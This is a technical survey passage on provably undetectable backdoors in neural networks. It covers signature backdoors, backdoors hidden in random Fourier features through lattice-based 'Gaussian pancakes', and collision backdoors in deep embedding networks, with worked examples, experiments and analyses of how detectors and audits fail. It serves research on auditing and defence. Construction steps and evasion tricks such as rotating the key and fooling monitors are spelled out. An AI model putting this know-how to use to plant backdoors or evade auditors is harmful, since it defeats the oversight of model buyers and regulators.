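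The attack does not carry over directly, because an encryption network contains a secret key while a verification circuit contains only a public one. The danger for a signature backdoor is that the circuit might accept something that is not a signature. A unit that switches on when two inputs add up to 2 responds the same way to 1.5 and 0.5 as to 1 and 1, and the proof of unforgeability doesn't cover inputs that aren't bits. Rounding every input to a bit first would solve this, but ReLU units, the usual kind in modern networks, cannot produce the sudden jump that exact rounding requires.

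Gerault and colleagues give a general method for building cryptography into ReLU networks and prove it secure. The method adds a fixed number of layers. In September 2026, Kim and Lee reported in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* that they had attacked the protected AES network by exploiting computers' floating-point arithmetic. Kim and Lee consider it an open question whether the method can be proved secure at finite precision.

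### A working version for image classifiers

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers and measured how well it works on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand classes). The classifier and the signature verifier are separate blocks of software.

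To make a trigger, the attacker signs a message containing a chosen text and the image's correct label, then hides the message and signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels. This changes each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is invisible to the eye. When an image arrives, a decoder extracts these bits and the verifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the system swaps the score of the classifier's top-scoring class with the score of the class numbered one below the correct label, so the answer is wrong.

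A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 low-order bits. A signature from the widely used Ed25519 scheme takes 512 bits and fits easily. A signature from Dilithium2, a lattice-based scheme designed to resist quantum computers, takes over 19,000 bits and fits only in the ImageNet pictures.

In a ResNet-18 network, valid triggers reduced accuracy from 92.26 to 0.80 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11 to 1.03 per cent on ImageNet. When the attacker put the message and signature in the wrong pixels, accuracy was 92.29 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 80.11 per cent on ImageNet, so hiding data in the images did not itself reduce accuracy. These figures show that the key-holder can activate the backdoor reliably, but the claim that it is undetectable rests on the proof.

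Decoding time is a practical problem for the attacker. Decoding a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the picture with a clean ResNet-18, though the relative delay is smaller for larger networks. Under the definition of black-box undetectability, the auditor sees the model's answers but not how long they take. But the decoder runs on every image, so a customer who knows how fast a clean model should be might notice the delay without seeing a trigger. Ngo and colleagues suggest decoding in parallel to reduce the delay.

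Their design also loses non-replicability, although they claim to keep it. The signature covers the text and the label but not the picture, so anyone who obtains one triggered image can copy all its lowest-order bits onto another image of the same size, and the verifier will find the same valid message and signature. This doesn't work in the original construction, because the signature covers all the rest of the input. An attacker could fix the image version by also signing a hash of the bits that the message and signature leave unchanged.

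Earlier in 2025, van Harskamp had attached the RSA version to TinyBERT, a small language model that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The backdoor left the model's accuracy unchanged, but the signature is much harder to hide in text than in a picture. It appears as 256 hexadecimal characters at the end of the input, which any human reader would notice.

### Watermarks and access control

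A model's owner can also benefit from the same mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier against adversarial examples by checking the signatures on its inputs. Ngo and colleagues tried three protective uses.

For user authentication, they reversed the rule so that the model gives its real answer only to someone with a valid key. Authorised users got the normal accuracy, while everyone else got 9.91 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as guessing.

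To trace leaks, they simulated 100 users and gave each a copy of the model with its own secret labels for a set of 100 test images. Each copy matched its own labels perfectly. It matched another user's labels an average of 10.04 per cent of the time for CIFAR-10, and never more than 23 per cent. For ImageNet, the average was 0.10 per cent and the maximum 2 per cent. An owner who finds a leaked copy can therefore tell whose it was.

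The watermark works in a similar way. The owner gives an independent auditor a set of signed images with deliberately wrong labels. With valid signatures, the model reproduced all of these labels; without them, it reproduced 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Retraining the classifier doesn't weaken the watermark, because the verifier is a separate block.

That separation also makes the watermark easy to remove. Ngo and colleagues imagine a thief who steals the model and offers it as a competing service, but a thief with the files could delete the verifier. They acknowledge that their protective schemes require outsiders to have only black-box access, and that the watermark does not protect against someone who trains an imitation on the model's answers. Bogdanov and colleagues propose a proof of authorship that needs no separate verifier inside the model, because the backdoor is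 in the weights.

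## Backdoors that reading the weights cannot find: tampering with the random numbers

A signature backdoor needs a verification circuit, which an auditor who reads the weights may notice. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that needs no such circuit. It works in networks whose first layer has random, untrained weights. The malicious trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and changes only the source of the random numbers. The network has the same size and form as an honestly trained one, and its weights look just as random to anyone without the key.

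### Random Fourier features

In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed random Fourier features as a fast substitute for kernel methods. A kernel method classifies an input by measuring how similar it is to the training examples, which is slow when there are many of them. Rahimi and Recht instead computed a fixed number of random measurements of each input, called features, and trained a simple classifier on those. The result is a network with one hidden layer:

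*h*(*x*) = sgn( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)) )

Here *x* is the input, a list of *d* numbers, and the sum runs over *m* features. Feature *i* has a list of *d* weights, *g*ᵢ, and a phase *b*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of *x* and adds the results. *w*ᵢ is the feature's weight in the final decision, and sgn gives +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one.

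We can think of ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ as a number of turns round a circle. The cosine is 1 at the starting point, −1 after half a turn and 1 again after a whole turn, so adding whole turns doesn't change a feature.

The program draws every entry of *g*ᵢ from the standard Gaussian distribution and every phase uniformly from 0 to 1. Training does not change these values and sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. A network with 64 inputs and 1,200 features has 76,800 random weights and 1,200 random phases, but only 1,200 trained weights.

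The features of two inputs become less similar as the distance *r* between the inputs grows. Their average correlation is e^(−2π²*r*²), which is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and less than 0.01 at a distance of 0.5, where the features are practically unrelated.

### Hiding a direction in Gaussian noise

The malicious trainer needs first-layer weights that look Gaussian but have a secret regularity. The Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021, supplies them. Fix a secret direction *s* in *k* dimensions, as a vector of length 1. Each sample is a pair (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of *k* Gaussian numbers and

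*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

The error *e* is a small random number drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation β, γ is a fixed number of at least 2√*k*, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish a list of such pairs from a list in which every *z* is an unrelated random number between 0 and 1.

If the whole turns were still there and the errors were zero, each pair would give one linear equation in the *k* entries of *s*, and *k* pairs would be enough to solve for *s*. Without the whole turns, an auditor doesn't know which equation each pair gives, and the errors spoil attempts to combine the pairs.

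The trainer turns these pairs into network weights by keeping only the *y*'s whose *z* is very close to ½ and discarding the *z*'s. For every remaining *y*, γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. The vector *v* = γ*s* is the backdoor key.

The remaining points lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to *s* and 1/γ apart, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers blur together when the points are projected onto almost any other direction than *s*. Suppose *k* is 64 and γ is 16, its minimum. An auditor who projects the points onto a direction just three degrees from *s* sees a bell curve with ripples of about two parts in a million, far too faint to detect in a few thousand weight vectors. A random direction falls within three degrees of *s* with probability below 10⁻⁸⁰.

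The input usually has many more coordinates than the key needs, so the trainer picks *k* of the *d* positions at random. In each *g*ᵢ, the trainer fills those positions from the pancake distribution and the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. The key is zero outside the chosen positions.

From here on, the malicious trainer draws the phases, trains the output weights on the client's data and delivers the network, exactly as an honest trainer would. The auditor may have the data, all the weights and even the list of random numbers, which is just the first layer and the phases. If the auditor reruns the training with those numbers, the result is the same network, which confirms only that the trainer used the numbers in the list.

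The proof of undetectability is the reduction from the first section, with pancakes as the patterned source. It applies exactly because the same honest training produces an honest network from a Gaussian first layer and a backdoored one from a pancake first layer.

### Half a turn

To use the backdoor, the key-holder adds the key *v* to the input *x*, giving *x*′ = *x* + *v*. This shifts the angle in each feature's cosine by ⟨*g*ᵢ, *v*⟩ turns, which is a whole number plus a half. The whole turns have no effect, and the half turn reverses the cosine's sign. When every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, which reverses the model's answer.

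An example network has three inputs and three features, with phases 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and output weights 2, −1 and 1. The input is *x* = (0.2, 0.4, 1.0). The key is *v* = (1, 2, 0), so it does not change the third coordinate.

| Weights *g*ᵢ | Turns before | Cosine before | Turns the key adds | Turns after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.809 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.809 |
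| (−0.7, 0.6, −1.1) | −0.8 | 0.309 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.309 |
| (0.9, −0.7, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.809 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.809 |

Before the change, the total is 2 × 0.809 − 0.309 − 0.809 = 0.5, and the network outputs +1. After the change, the input is (1.2, 2.4, 1.0), the total is −0.5, and the network outputs −1. None of the nine weights looks unusual, and the pattern shows only when someone multiplies each row by the key.

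In a real backdoored network, the products are only close to half-integers. If the first product were 1.51 instead of 1.5, the first cosine would change from −0.809 to −0.844 and the total would be −0.57, so the answer would still flip. Small errors like this matter only if the original total is very close to zero.

### What the theorem guarantees

For this reason Goldwasser and colleagues assume a margin. They scale the vector of output weights to length 1 and require the sum in the formula to be at least 1/*m*^*a* away from zero on every valid input, for some constant *a*. If each product is within *d*^(−*b*) of a half-integer, the errors change the sum by at most about √*m* · *d*^(−*b*), which the trainer can make smaller than the margin by choosing a large enough *b*. If some inputs violate the assumption, the backdoor still works on the rest, and standard methods for finding adversarial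 examples could deal with inputs very near the boundary.

With this assumption the theorem holds for every data distribution and every constant *c*. The key changes at most *d*^(1/*c*) coordinates and moves the input a distance of 2*d*^(1/(2*c*)). The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the lattice hypothesis about GapSVP and SIVP is true. In 2022 Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and a co-author strengthened the link to standard cryptography with a direct reduction from ordinary learning with errors to the continuous problem, whose hardness therefore also follows from assumptions about non-quantum computers.

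With 10,000 inputs and *c* = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates and moves the input a distance of 20. With *c* = 4, it changes only 10 coordinates and moves the input 6.3. But the number of changed coordinates is also the dimension of the lattice problem that hides the key. The theorem still holds at *c* = 4 because *d*^(1/4) grows as a power of *d*, but in a network of this size the lattice problem would have only 10 dimensions, which makes it easy to solve. An auditor would also have to find the 10 positions among 10,000, but the lattice proof doesn't show how hard that is. For a 500-dimensional lattice problem, the key would have to change 500 coordinates and move the input about 45.

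These distances are small compared with the √*d* that the geometric argument allows for natural adversarial examples only if *k* is much smaller than *d*. Whatever *k* the trainer chooses, they are never small compared with the distance over which the network's features change. The changed coordinates move by about 2 each (root mean square), while inputs half a unit apart already have unrelated features. Making the network smoother does not help the trainer. If the honest program draws first-layer weights a tenth of the standard size, so that answers change more slowly between inputs, the key has to be ten times as long to produce the same half turns.

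The theorem covers any method of training the output weights, including methods that certify the output layer as robust. Such a certificate guarantees that small changes in the features will not change the answer. The key reverses all the features at once, which is a large change, so even a correct certificate offers no protection against it.

The theorem does not cover networks in which gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, also adjusts the first layer. Most modern networks are trained this way. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore present the construction as a proof of concept, and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive such training.

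### Why spectral detectors fail

Several detectors from before 2022 are spectral, meaning they look for directions in which data vary unusually. Tran, Li and Madry published one in 2018, and Hayase and colleagues another in 2021. Training examples that an attacker has poisoned often produce a common shift inside the network, which stands out as a direction of high variance.

Pancakes have no direction in which the variance is noticeably different. Along *s* the weights lie in layers, but the sizes of the layers follow a bell curve with nearly the same variance as an ordinary Gaussian. With γ = 16, the two variances agree to over a thousand decimal places. Any difference in variance that an auditor measures in a real network comes from sampling noise, which is just as large in an honest network.

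Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier lower bounds for close relatives of the problem as evidence that broader families of detectors would fail. The bounds apply to statistical-query algorithms, which can query averages over the data but cannot access individual samples. Such an algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries, or impossibly precise answers, to find the layers. Many common data-analysis techniques are of this kind, and the bounds, unlike the lattice result, rest on no hardness assumption. They do not cover every efficient algorithm, so the lattice hypothesis is still necessary.

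An auditor with unlimited time could find the key. A polynomial number of weight vectors contains enough information to identify *s*, so the auditor could try every direction on a fine enough grid, with every choice of *k* positions, and eventually detect the tampered layers. The backdoor's secrecy is therefore purely computational, because it depends on the auditor having limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues set out to remove this dependence with their backdoors for deep networks.

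### Random ReLU networks

The method does not depend on cosines. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that uses ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The honest program draws Gaussian first-layer weights *g*ᵢ, computes ReLU(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩) for each unit and averages the results. The network outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ, the only number set in training.

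The malicious trainer draws weights that vary slightly more in one secret direction *s*. The variance is 1 + θ along *s* and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The vector *s* has length 1 and only *d*^α nonzero entries, where *d* is the number of inputs and α is below ½. Finding *s* from the weights is an instance of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction in which data vary most when that direction involves only a few coordinates. With about as many units as inputs and a suitably small θ, chance variation between samples hides the extra variance, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can detect it.

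The key-holder adds λ*s* to the input, which makes the sums entering the units spread out more in both directions. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average output rises. For a Gaussian sum with standard deviation σ, the average ReLU output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ. An ordinary input of length 1 gives σ = 1 and an average of about 0.40. If θ is 0.5, λ is 3 and *x* is at right angles to *s*, σ rises to √(1 + 9 × 1.5), or 3.8, and the average to 1.52. The backdoor can change −1 to +1 but not the reverse.

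An outsider can achieve something similar without a key by doubling every entry of the input, which exactly doubles the average. This trick fails if the user first rescales every input to length 1, but the key still works. In the example, the rescaled trigger gives an average of about 0.48 instead of 0.40. But after rescaling, the honest network gives almost the same average for every input, so it is hardly a useful classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise the construction, and they describe the honest network as a reasonable heuristic or a starting point for further training. Later work has used the same kind of hidden spike in backdoors for pre-trained classifiers.

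This construction relies on a different assumption, about the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss for each pair of *n* points decides whether a line joins them. Someone then either leaves the lines as they are or picks a random group of points and joins every pair within it, which makes the group a clique. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone added a clique if its size grows more slowly than √*n*.

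Planted clique is a weaker foundation than lattices in two ways. First, its hardness is assumed directly for random graphs, whereas the lattice results tie the hardness of random instances to that of the hardest ones. Second, an exhaustive search over small groups of points solves it in time *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, which is more than polynomial but much less than the best known algorithms need for the lattice problems.

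### One trigger gives away the key

The cosine backdoor adds the same key to every input, so Snoogle's first customer can recover the key by subtracting the original application from the altered one, then use it to alter anyone's application. Snoogle therefore cannot sell single uses of this backdoor, although it could with the signature backdoor.

Once the key leaks, anyone with the network can also prove in seconds that the backdoor exists, though no efficient auditor could have found it without the key. They multiply the suspected key by each row of first-layer weights. In an honest network, about 2 per cent of the products would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer. In a carefully made backdoored network nearly all of them do, which chance cannot explain across 1,200 rows.

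Even without a leak, using the backdoor repeatedly may leave evidence. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* points out that a user who keeps logs could notice the same offset recurring across otherwise unrelated inputs. To see this, the bank would need to estimate what the inputs looked like before the change, for example from the same customers' earlier applications.

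### The tests of 2026

The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and its proof doesn't provide a program. Van Harskamp's 2025 thesis included a version for random Fourier features. In September 2026, a team from Old Dominion University and a US government laboratory published a fuller test in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They used only numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for scientific computing, to find out whether an attacker would need specialised cryptographic software.

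The team wrote two programs for drawing the pancake weights. The first draws Gaussian vectors and discards those whose product with the key is not close enough to a half-integer. This is simple but wasteful, since the fraction it keeps is only about twice the permitted error. For keys with 32 or more coordinates and a strict error limit, it would have to draw between ten million and a hundred million vectors to fill one network. The second program uses an exact formula for the distribution to pick a layer and then a point within it, so it discards nothing.

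In the main test, the network had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 coordinates. The backdoored network classified 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. Adding the key changed the answer 86.9 per cent of the time.

According to the theorem, the key always works, and the team traced the shortfall to their choice of *b*. Their program chose the smallest value that met one of the conditions in the proof, which let the products miss a half-integer by up to 0.1 of a turn. With the key's 10 coordinates in place of *d*, the bound on the total error, √*m* · *d*^(−*b*), was then 3.46, far too large to guarantee anything. When the team lowered the limit to 0.001 of a turn, the bound fell to 0.035, and the key changed the answer 99.8 or 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the program that drew the weights.

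In the main test, a random fake key changed the answer 48.9 per cent of the time. The team took this rate, about the same as a coin toss, as a sign that the backdoor responds specifically to the real key. But it also means that an outsider trying random shifts needs only about two attempts per input to change the answer, which supports the objection by Bogdanov and colleagues that this backdoor gives its owner little power that others lack.

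The team ran six statistical tests for signs of tampering. Three checked whether the first-layer weights followed a bell curve and whether any direction had unusually high variance. The other three compared the two networks on ordinary inputs, looking at the distribution of their scores, how often they gave each answer, and how confident they were. None of the six found a difference at the 5 per cent level, with either limit on the error. The team then varied the size of the network and the key, up to 128 inputs and 40 changed coordinates. The tests still found no difference, and the results showed no trend as the key covered a larger share of the input.

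These results are consistent with the theorem but are weak evidence for it. All six are general statistical tests, which pancakes should defeat even at modest sizes. None uses lattice reduction, the usual cryptographic attack on such problems, and none lets the auditor choose new queries based on earlier answers. The team also ran the tests on pairs of clean networks and again found no differences. This shows only that the tests rarely give false positives, although the team offered it as a check that the tests were powerful enough. A better check would have been to plant a crude backdoor and see whether the tests detected it.

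The team show that the attack is easy to carry out. Anyone competent in scientific Python could plant this backdoor. The team chose the sizes they tried for convenience, and they do not claim that detection is hard at those sizes. Making the backdoor secure against a serious cryptanalyst would require a much larger key.

Another 2026 project, CryptoAILab's *CryptoBackdoor*, tries to detect the backdoor when someone uses it. It is the code for *Rethinking the Stealthiness of Cryptographically Undetectable Backdoors in Practical RFF Learning*, a paper accepted by the data-mining conference KDD 2026. The code plants the backdoor in random-feature classifiers for CIFAR-10 images and for Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest cover type. Its detector flags any input whose infinity norm, the largest absolute value of any coordinate, exceeds a threshold.

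Such a simple check might work because the key is large in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the first-layer weights have their standard size, a key that moves each affected pixel by about 2 pushes many of them far outside the range of any real image. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns an auditor who sees the model but no triggers.

The malicious trainer could also make the changes less conspicuous. A Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, so the trainer can rotate the weights and key together without making the backdoor any easier to detect in the model. The rotated key has the same length but spreads over all the coordinates. A key built from 55 dimensions has a length of about 15, so after rotation it changes each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.27 on average. That would get past a high enough threshold, but it is more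 than a quarter of the full range from black to white, and a person looking at the picture would see it.

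## Deep networks that even unlimited computation cannot reliably tell apart

The cosine backdoor of 2022 is well hidden, but its key is of little use. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that outsiders can do better without it. A random shift of half a unit, far smaller than the key, may have a roughly even chance of changing the answer.

An undetectable backdoor can be worthless to a malicious trainer if it gives them no advantage over outsiders. Suppose Snoogle trains the bank's model honestly and runs a published search for adversarial examples whenever a customer pays. If the search always works, this arrangement fully meets the 2022 definition of an undetectable backdoor, because the model is an honestly trained one. But customers could run the same search themselves.

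In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor for deep networks that gives the key-holder a provable advantage. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of noticing it. In exchange, the key-holder gets a different and narrower kind of control.

### Collisions instead of flipped answers

The adversarial examples in the earlier sections exploit models that are too sensitive, so a small change to the input flips the answer. A model can also be too insensitive, giving the same response even after the input's content has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for such an input.

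Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, formally defined invariance-based adversarial examples as pairs of inputs to which the model responds identically although their correct labels differ. They describe a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This protects it against small changes in shade, but images that people see as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after the conversion. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that current defences cannot prevent this kind of error and errors caused by small perturbations at once. On handmade invariance-based examples, a model built to resist small perturbations agreed with human labellers only 12 per cent of the time.

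Bogdanov and colleagues use a looser definition, which does not mention correct labels. Two different inputs *x* and *x*′ are a δ-collision for a model *M* if

‖*M*(*x*′) − *M*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ

The backdoor key is a list *z* of +1s and −1s, one for each coordinate of the input. For any input *x*, the model gives almost the same output on *x* + *z* as on *x*.

The two inputs are geometrically far apart, at a distance of 100 if they have 10,000 coordinates. But in a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 255, a change of 1 per pixel is invisible, and a good model should ignore it. The key-holder can make a visible change by adding a multiple such as 50*z, as long as the values stay in range. This covers the picture in heavy static but still hardly changes the model's output.

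The key lets its holder change an input a great deal without affecting the output, so it does not turn a denied loan into an approved one. The more likely targets are systems that compare outputs, such as those using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar inputs get similar lists. A filter that compares uploads with the embeddings of banned pictures would report the static-covered version as a match. A monitor that compares today's readings with yesterday's would raise no alarm if someone had shifted every reading along *z*. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide a more powerful form of control in the same way.

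The backdoor's strength, a ratio, measures the key-holder's advantage. The numerator is the smallest difference in output, ‖*M*(*x*′) − *M*(*x*)‖, that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs. The denominator is the largest difference between *M*(*x* + *z*) and *M*(*x*) for any input *x*, where *z* is the key. The comparison favours the outsider, who needs only one good pair, while the key has to work on every input. A strength above 1 means that the key-holder can produce closer outputs than any efficient outsider can.

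### Three conditions on the network

The proof covers networks that meet three conditions, which are not equally realistic.

First, the initial layer must be a matrix **A** of random Gaussian weights that training leaves unchanged, and it must compress *n* input numbers into a much smaller set of *m* numbers. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed that a random projection nearly preserves the distances within any fixed set of points that is not too large, so a designer can have a legitimate reason to use such a layer: it shrinks the data without losing much. Like the 2022 theorem, this one does not cover the many deep networks whose first layer changes during training. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the weights need not be exactly Gaussian, but have not proved it.

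Second, the later layers together must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that they change the distance between any two points by a factor between two positive constants, α and β. Ordinary ReLU units violate this condition because they turn all negative numbers into 0 and so merge different inputs. Leaky ReLU units meet it because they multiply negative numbers by a small slope, usually 0.01. A later layer with fewer outputs than inputs also violates the condition because it erases some directions. Classifiers with ten classes usually end in such a layer, so the condition suits embedding networks better than classifiers.

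Some designers already limit stretching to make networks more robust. The limit on shrinking is needed for the security proof, which requires every collision to come from the first layer. If a network violates only this limit, the key-holder can still make collisions and the weights look no more suspicious, but people without the key may also find collisions easily in the later layers.

Third, the inputs must be whole numbers in a fixed range. This is the easiest condition to meet, since common image formats store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, explain why both parts of the condition matter. Any matrix that compresses its input sends some non-zero vector exactly to zero, and basic linear algebra easily finds one. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone could add this vector to an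 input and get a perfect collision. A fixed range alone would not stop them, because they could scale the vector down to fit, and neither would whole numbers alone, because they could scale it up until rounding hardly mattered.

### Planting a vector that the first layer erases

The malicious trainer starts by choosing *z* at random. If a row of **A** has 10,000 ordinary Gaussian weights, its inner product with *z* is typically about 100 in size. The trainer wants an inner product very close to zero in all *m* rows. Drawing rows until enough of them qualify would take far too long, but the trainer can construct each row directly:

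1. Draw a target *b* from a tiny interval around zero.
2. Draw an ordinary Gaussian row *a*.
3. Subtract (⟨*a*, *z*⟩ − *b*)/*n* times *z* from the row, which makes its inner product with *z* exactly *b*.

For example, take the row (0.9, 0.3, −0.5, 1.1), the key (1, −1, 1, 1) and a target of 0. The inner product of the row and the key is 1.2, so the trainer subtracts 0.3 times the key from the row. The new row is (0.6, 0.6, −0.8, 0.8), and its inner product with the key is 0. In a row of 10,000 weights, the correction to each weight is typically about 0.01.

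The trainer then trains the later layers exactly as an honest trainer would. When the key-holder submits *x* + *z*, the first layer computes **A***x* + **A***z*, which is almost equal to **A***x*, and the later layers can magnify the difference by at most β.

Unlimited computing power does little to help the auditor because honest matrices have such vectors too. There are 2ⁿ possible lists of signs. If a random row nearly erases any given list with probability *q*, then all *m* rows do so with probability *q*ᵐ, and an honest matrix nearly erases 2ⁿ*q*ᵐ lists on average. The trainer picks an interval wide enough to make *q* slightly larger than 2^(−*n*/*m*), which puts this average above 1. An auditor who checked every list would therefore expect to find some in an honest network too. The main difference is that the malicious trainer knows one of these lists and an honest trainer does not.

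The two kinds of matrix do not match perfectly, because planting favours matrices that erase many lists. A matrix that erases twice as many lists is twice as likely to be produced. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the number of lists erased varies little from one matrix to the next. Cryptographers' hash functions have algebraic symmetries that make this step easy, and for some of them the number is always the same. A neural network has no such symmetry, since nearby inputs produce nearby outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues found that most of the variation nevertheless comes from pairs of lists that are almost at right angles, because there are enormously many such pairs, although each contributes very little.

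### Why outsiders cannot find one

With a single row, the outsider must split a list of numbers into two piles with almost equal sums, a classic hard problem called number partitioning. With many rows, the same split has to balance every row at once.

The best known efficient method for many rows comes from Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer. It goes through the columns one at a time and picks the sign that keeps the running totals small. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that no efficient algorithm can do much better if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Their proof shows how anyone with a better algorithm could shorten the vectors of an arbitrary lattice:

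1. Scatter random points so widely that their positions within the lattice's cells are practically uniform. These positions then contain almost no trace of which lattice it was.
2. Use the positions as the columns of a matrix and run the algorithm on it. It returns signs that make the columns nearly cancel.
3. Add up the original points with the same signs. The sum lies very close to a lattice point, and a small correction gives a lattice vector shorter than those in the starting basis.

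The proof requires many more columns than rows, so it does not apply when *n* is a fixed multiple of *m*.

In their 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the analysis to whole numbers between −*B* and *B*, and found that the wider range helps an outsider by a factor of about *B* at most. They also showed that methods that, like Bansal and Spencer's, fix each coordinate before seeing the next column cannot do much better than they already do. The lattice proof covers every efficient algorithm, but leaves a gap between what it rules out and what known methods achieve.

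For *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, with constant factors ignored, the sizes compare as follows:

| List of signs | Typical size of each first-layer output |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 100 |
| Found by the best known efficient method | 10 |
| Limit for any efficient method, from the lattice proof | 1 |
| The planted key | 10⁻²⁸ |

### What an advantage of 0.1 means

The theorem bounds the auditor's success by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks. This is the largest advantage (the gap between the alarm rates on backdoored and honest networks) that any test can have, however long it takes. According to the theorem,

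- the total variation distance is at most of order √(*m*/*n*);
- the strength is at least of order 2^(*n*/*m*), divided by √(*nm*) and by the distortion β/α of the later layers.

With 10,000 inputs and 100 first-layer outputs, and ignoring hidden factors, no auditor has an advantage of more than about 0.1 in telling the networks apart, and the backdoor's strength is dominated by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. One of the hidden factors is logarithmic, and including it would roughly double the 0.1.

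The guaranteed strength falls quickly with depth. Dividing by √(*nm*) reduces it by a factor of 1,000, and each layer of leaky ReLU units with a slope of 0.01 reduces it by another factor of 100. In a ten-layer network whose later matrices do not distort distances at all, it falls from 10³⁰ to about 10⁷. At 14 layers the guarantee is gone, although the key may still perform better than guaranteed.

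Ordinary computer arithmetic imposes another limit. The proof allows as many digits as the calculation needs, but networks commonly store weights as 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. If the trainer rounds 10,000 weights per row to that precision, the first layer's response to the key rises from 10⁻²⁸ to around 10⁻⁶. That is still about a million times smaller than the smallest response the lattice proof allows an outsider to achieve.

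An advantage of 0.1 makes a single audit nearly useless. An auditor who wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean networks can catch at most 15 per cent of backdoored ones. If a network is equally likely to be clean or backdoored, the auditor will judge it correctly at most 55 per cent of the time.

The figure of 0.1 alone would still allow a test that recognises one backdoored network in ten with certainty. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out with a stricter measure, Rényi divergence, which implies that any sign present in 10 per cent of backdoored networks must also be present in about 1 per cent of clean ones. The proof that outsiders cannot find collisions depends on the same measure, because the lattice results concern honest matrices and the outsider is attacking a planted one. An attack that succeeds on planted matrices with probability *p* must succeed on honest ones with probability about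 *p*², so if *p*² is negligible, *p* is too.

Though small, 0.1 is not negligible in the cryptographers' sense, because √(*m*/*n*) shrinks too slowly as the network grows. This backdoor therefore fails the strict 2022 definition of undetectability, even for efficient auditors. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a quick test that adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. Planting the backdoor removes nearly all the randomness in one direction of each row, so in the example the total averages about 999,900 instead of 1,000,000. But the total varies by about 1,400 from one network to the next, so even with the best cut-off the test flags 51.4 per cent of backdoored networks and 48.6 per cent of honest ones.

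An auditor can tell honest networks from backdoored ones more reliably by examining many from one trainer. If 2,000 independently made networks are either all honest or all backdoored, an auditor who judges them by the average of their totals will be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. No method can do very much with just a few networks, because the bound on the advantage grows only with the square root of their number and is about 0.3 for ten networks. A regulator who inspects everything a large supplier makes is therefore better placed to detect backdoors than a bank that buys one model.

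These figures assume that the trainer picks a new key for every network. Two honest matrices practically never erase the same list of signs, so a trainer who used a key twice would lose the protection against auditors with unlimited computation. An efficient auditor would still face a difficult search.

### Tests on clothing pictures and small matrices

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network produces embeddings, and its frozen first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. During training, a penalty limited how much the later layers distorted distances. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings got about 89 per cent of the test pictures right, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The network could therefore still learn something useful under the three conditions.

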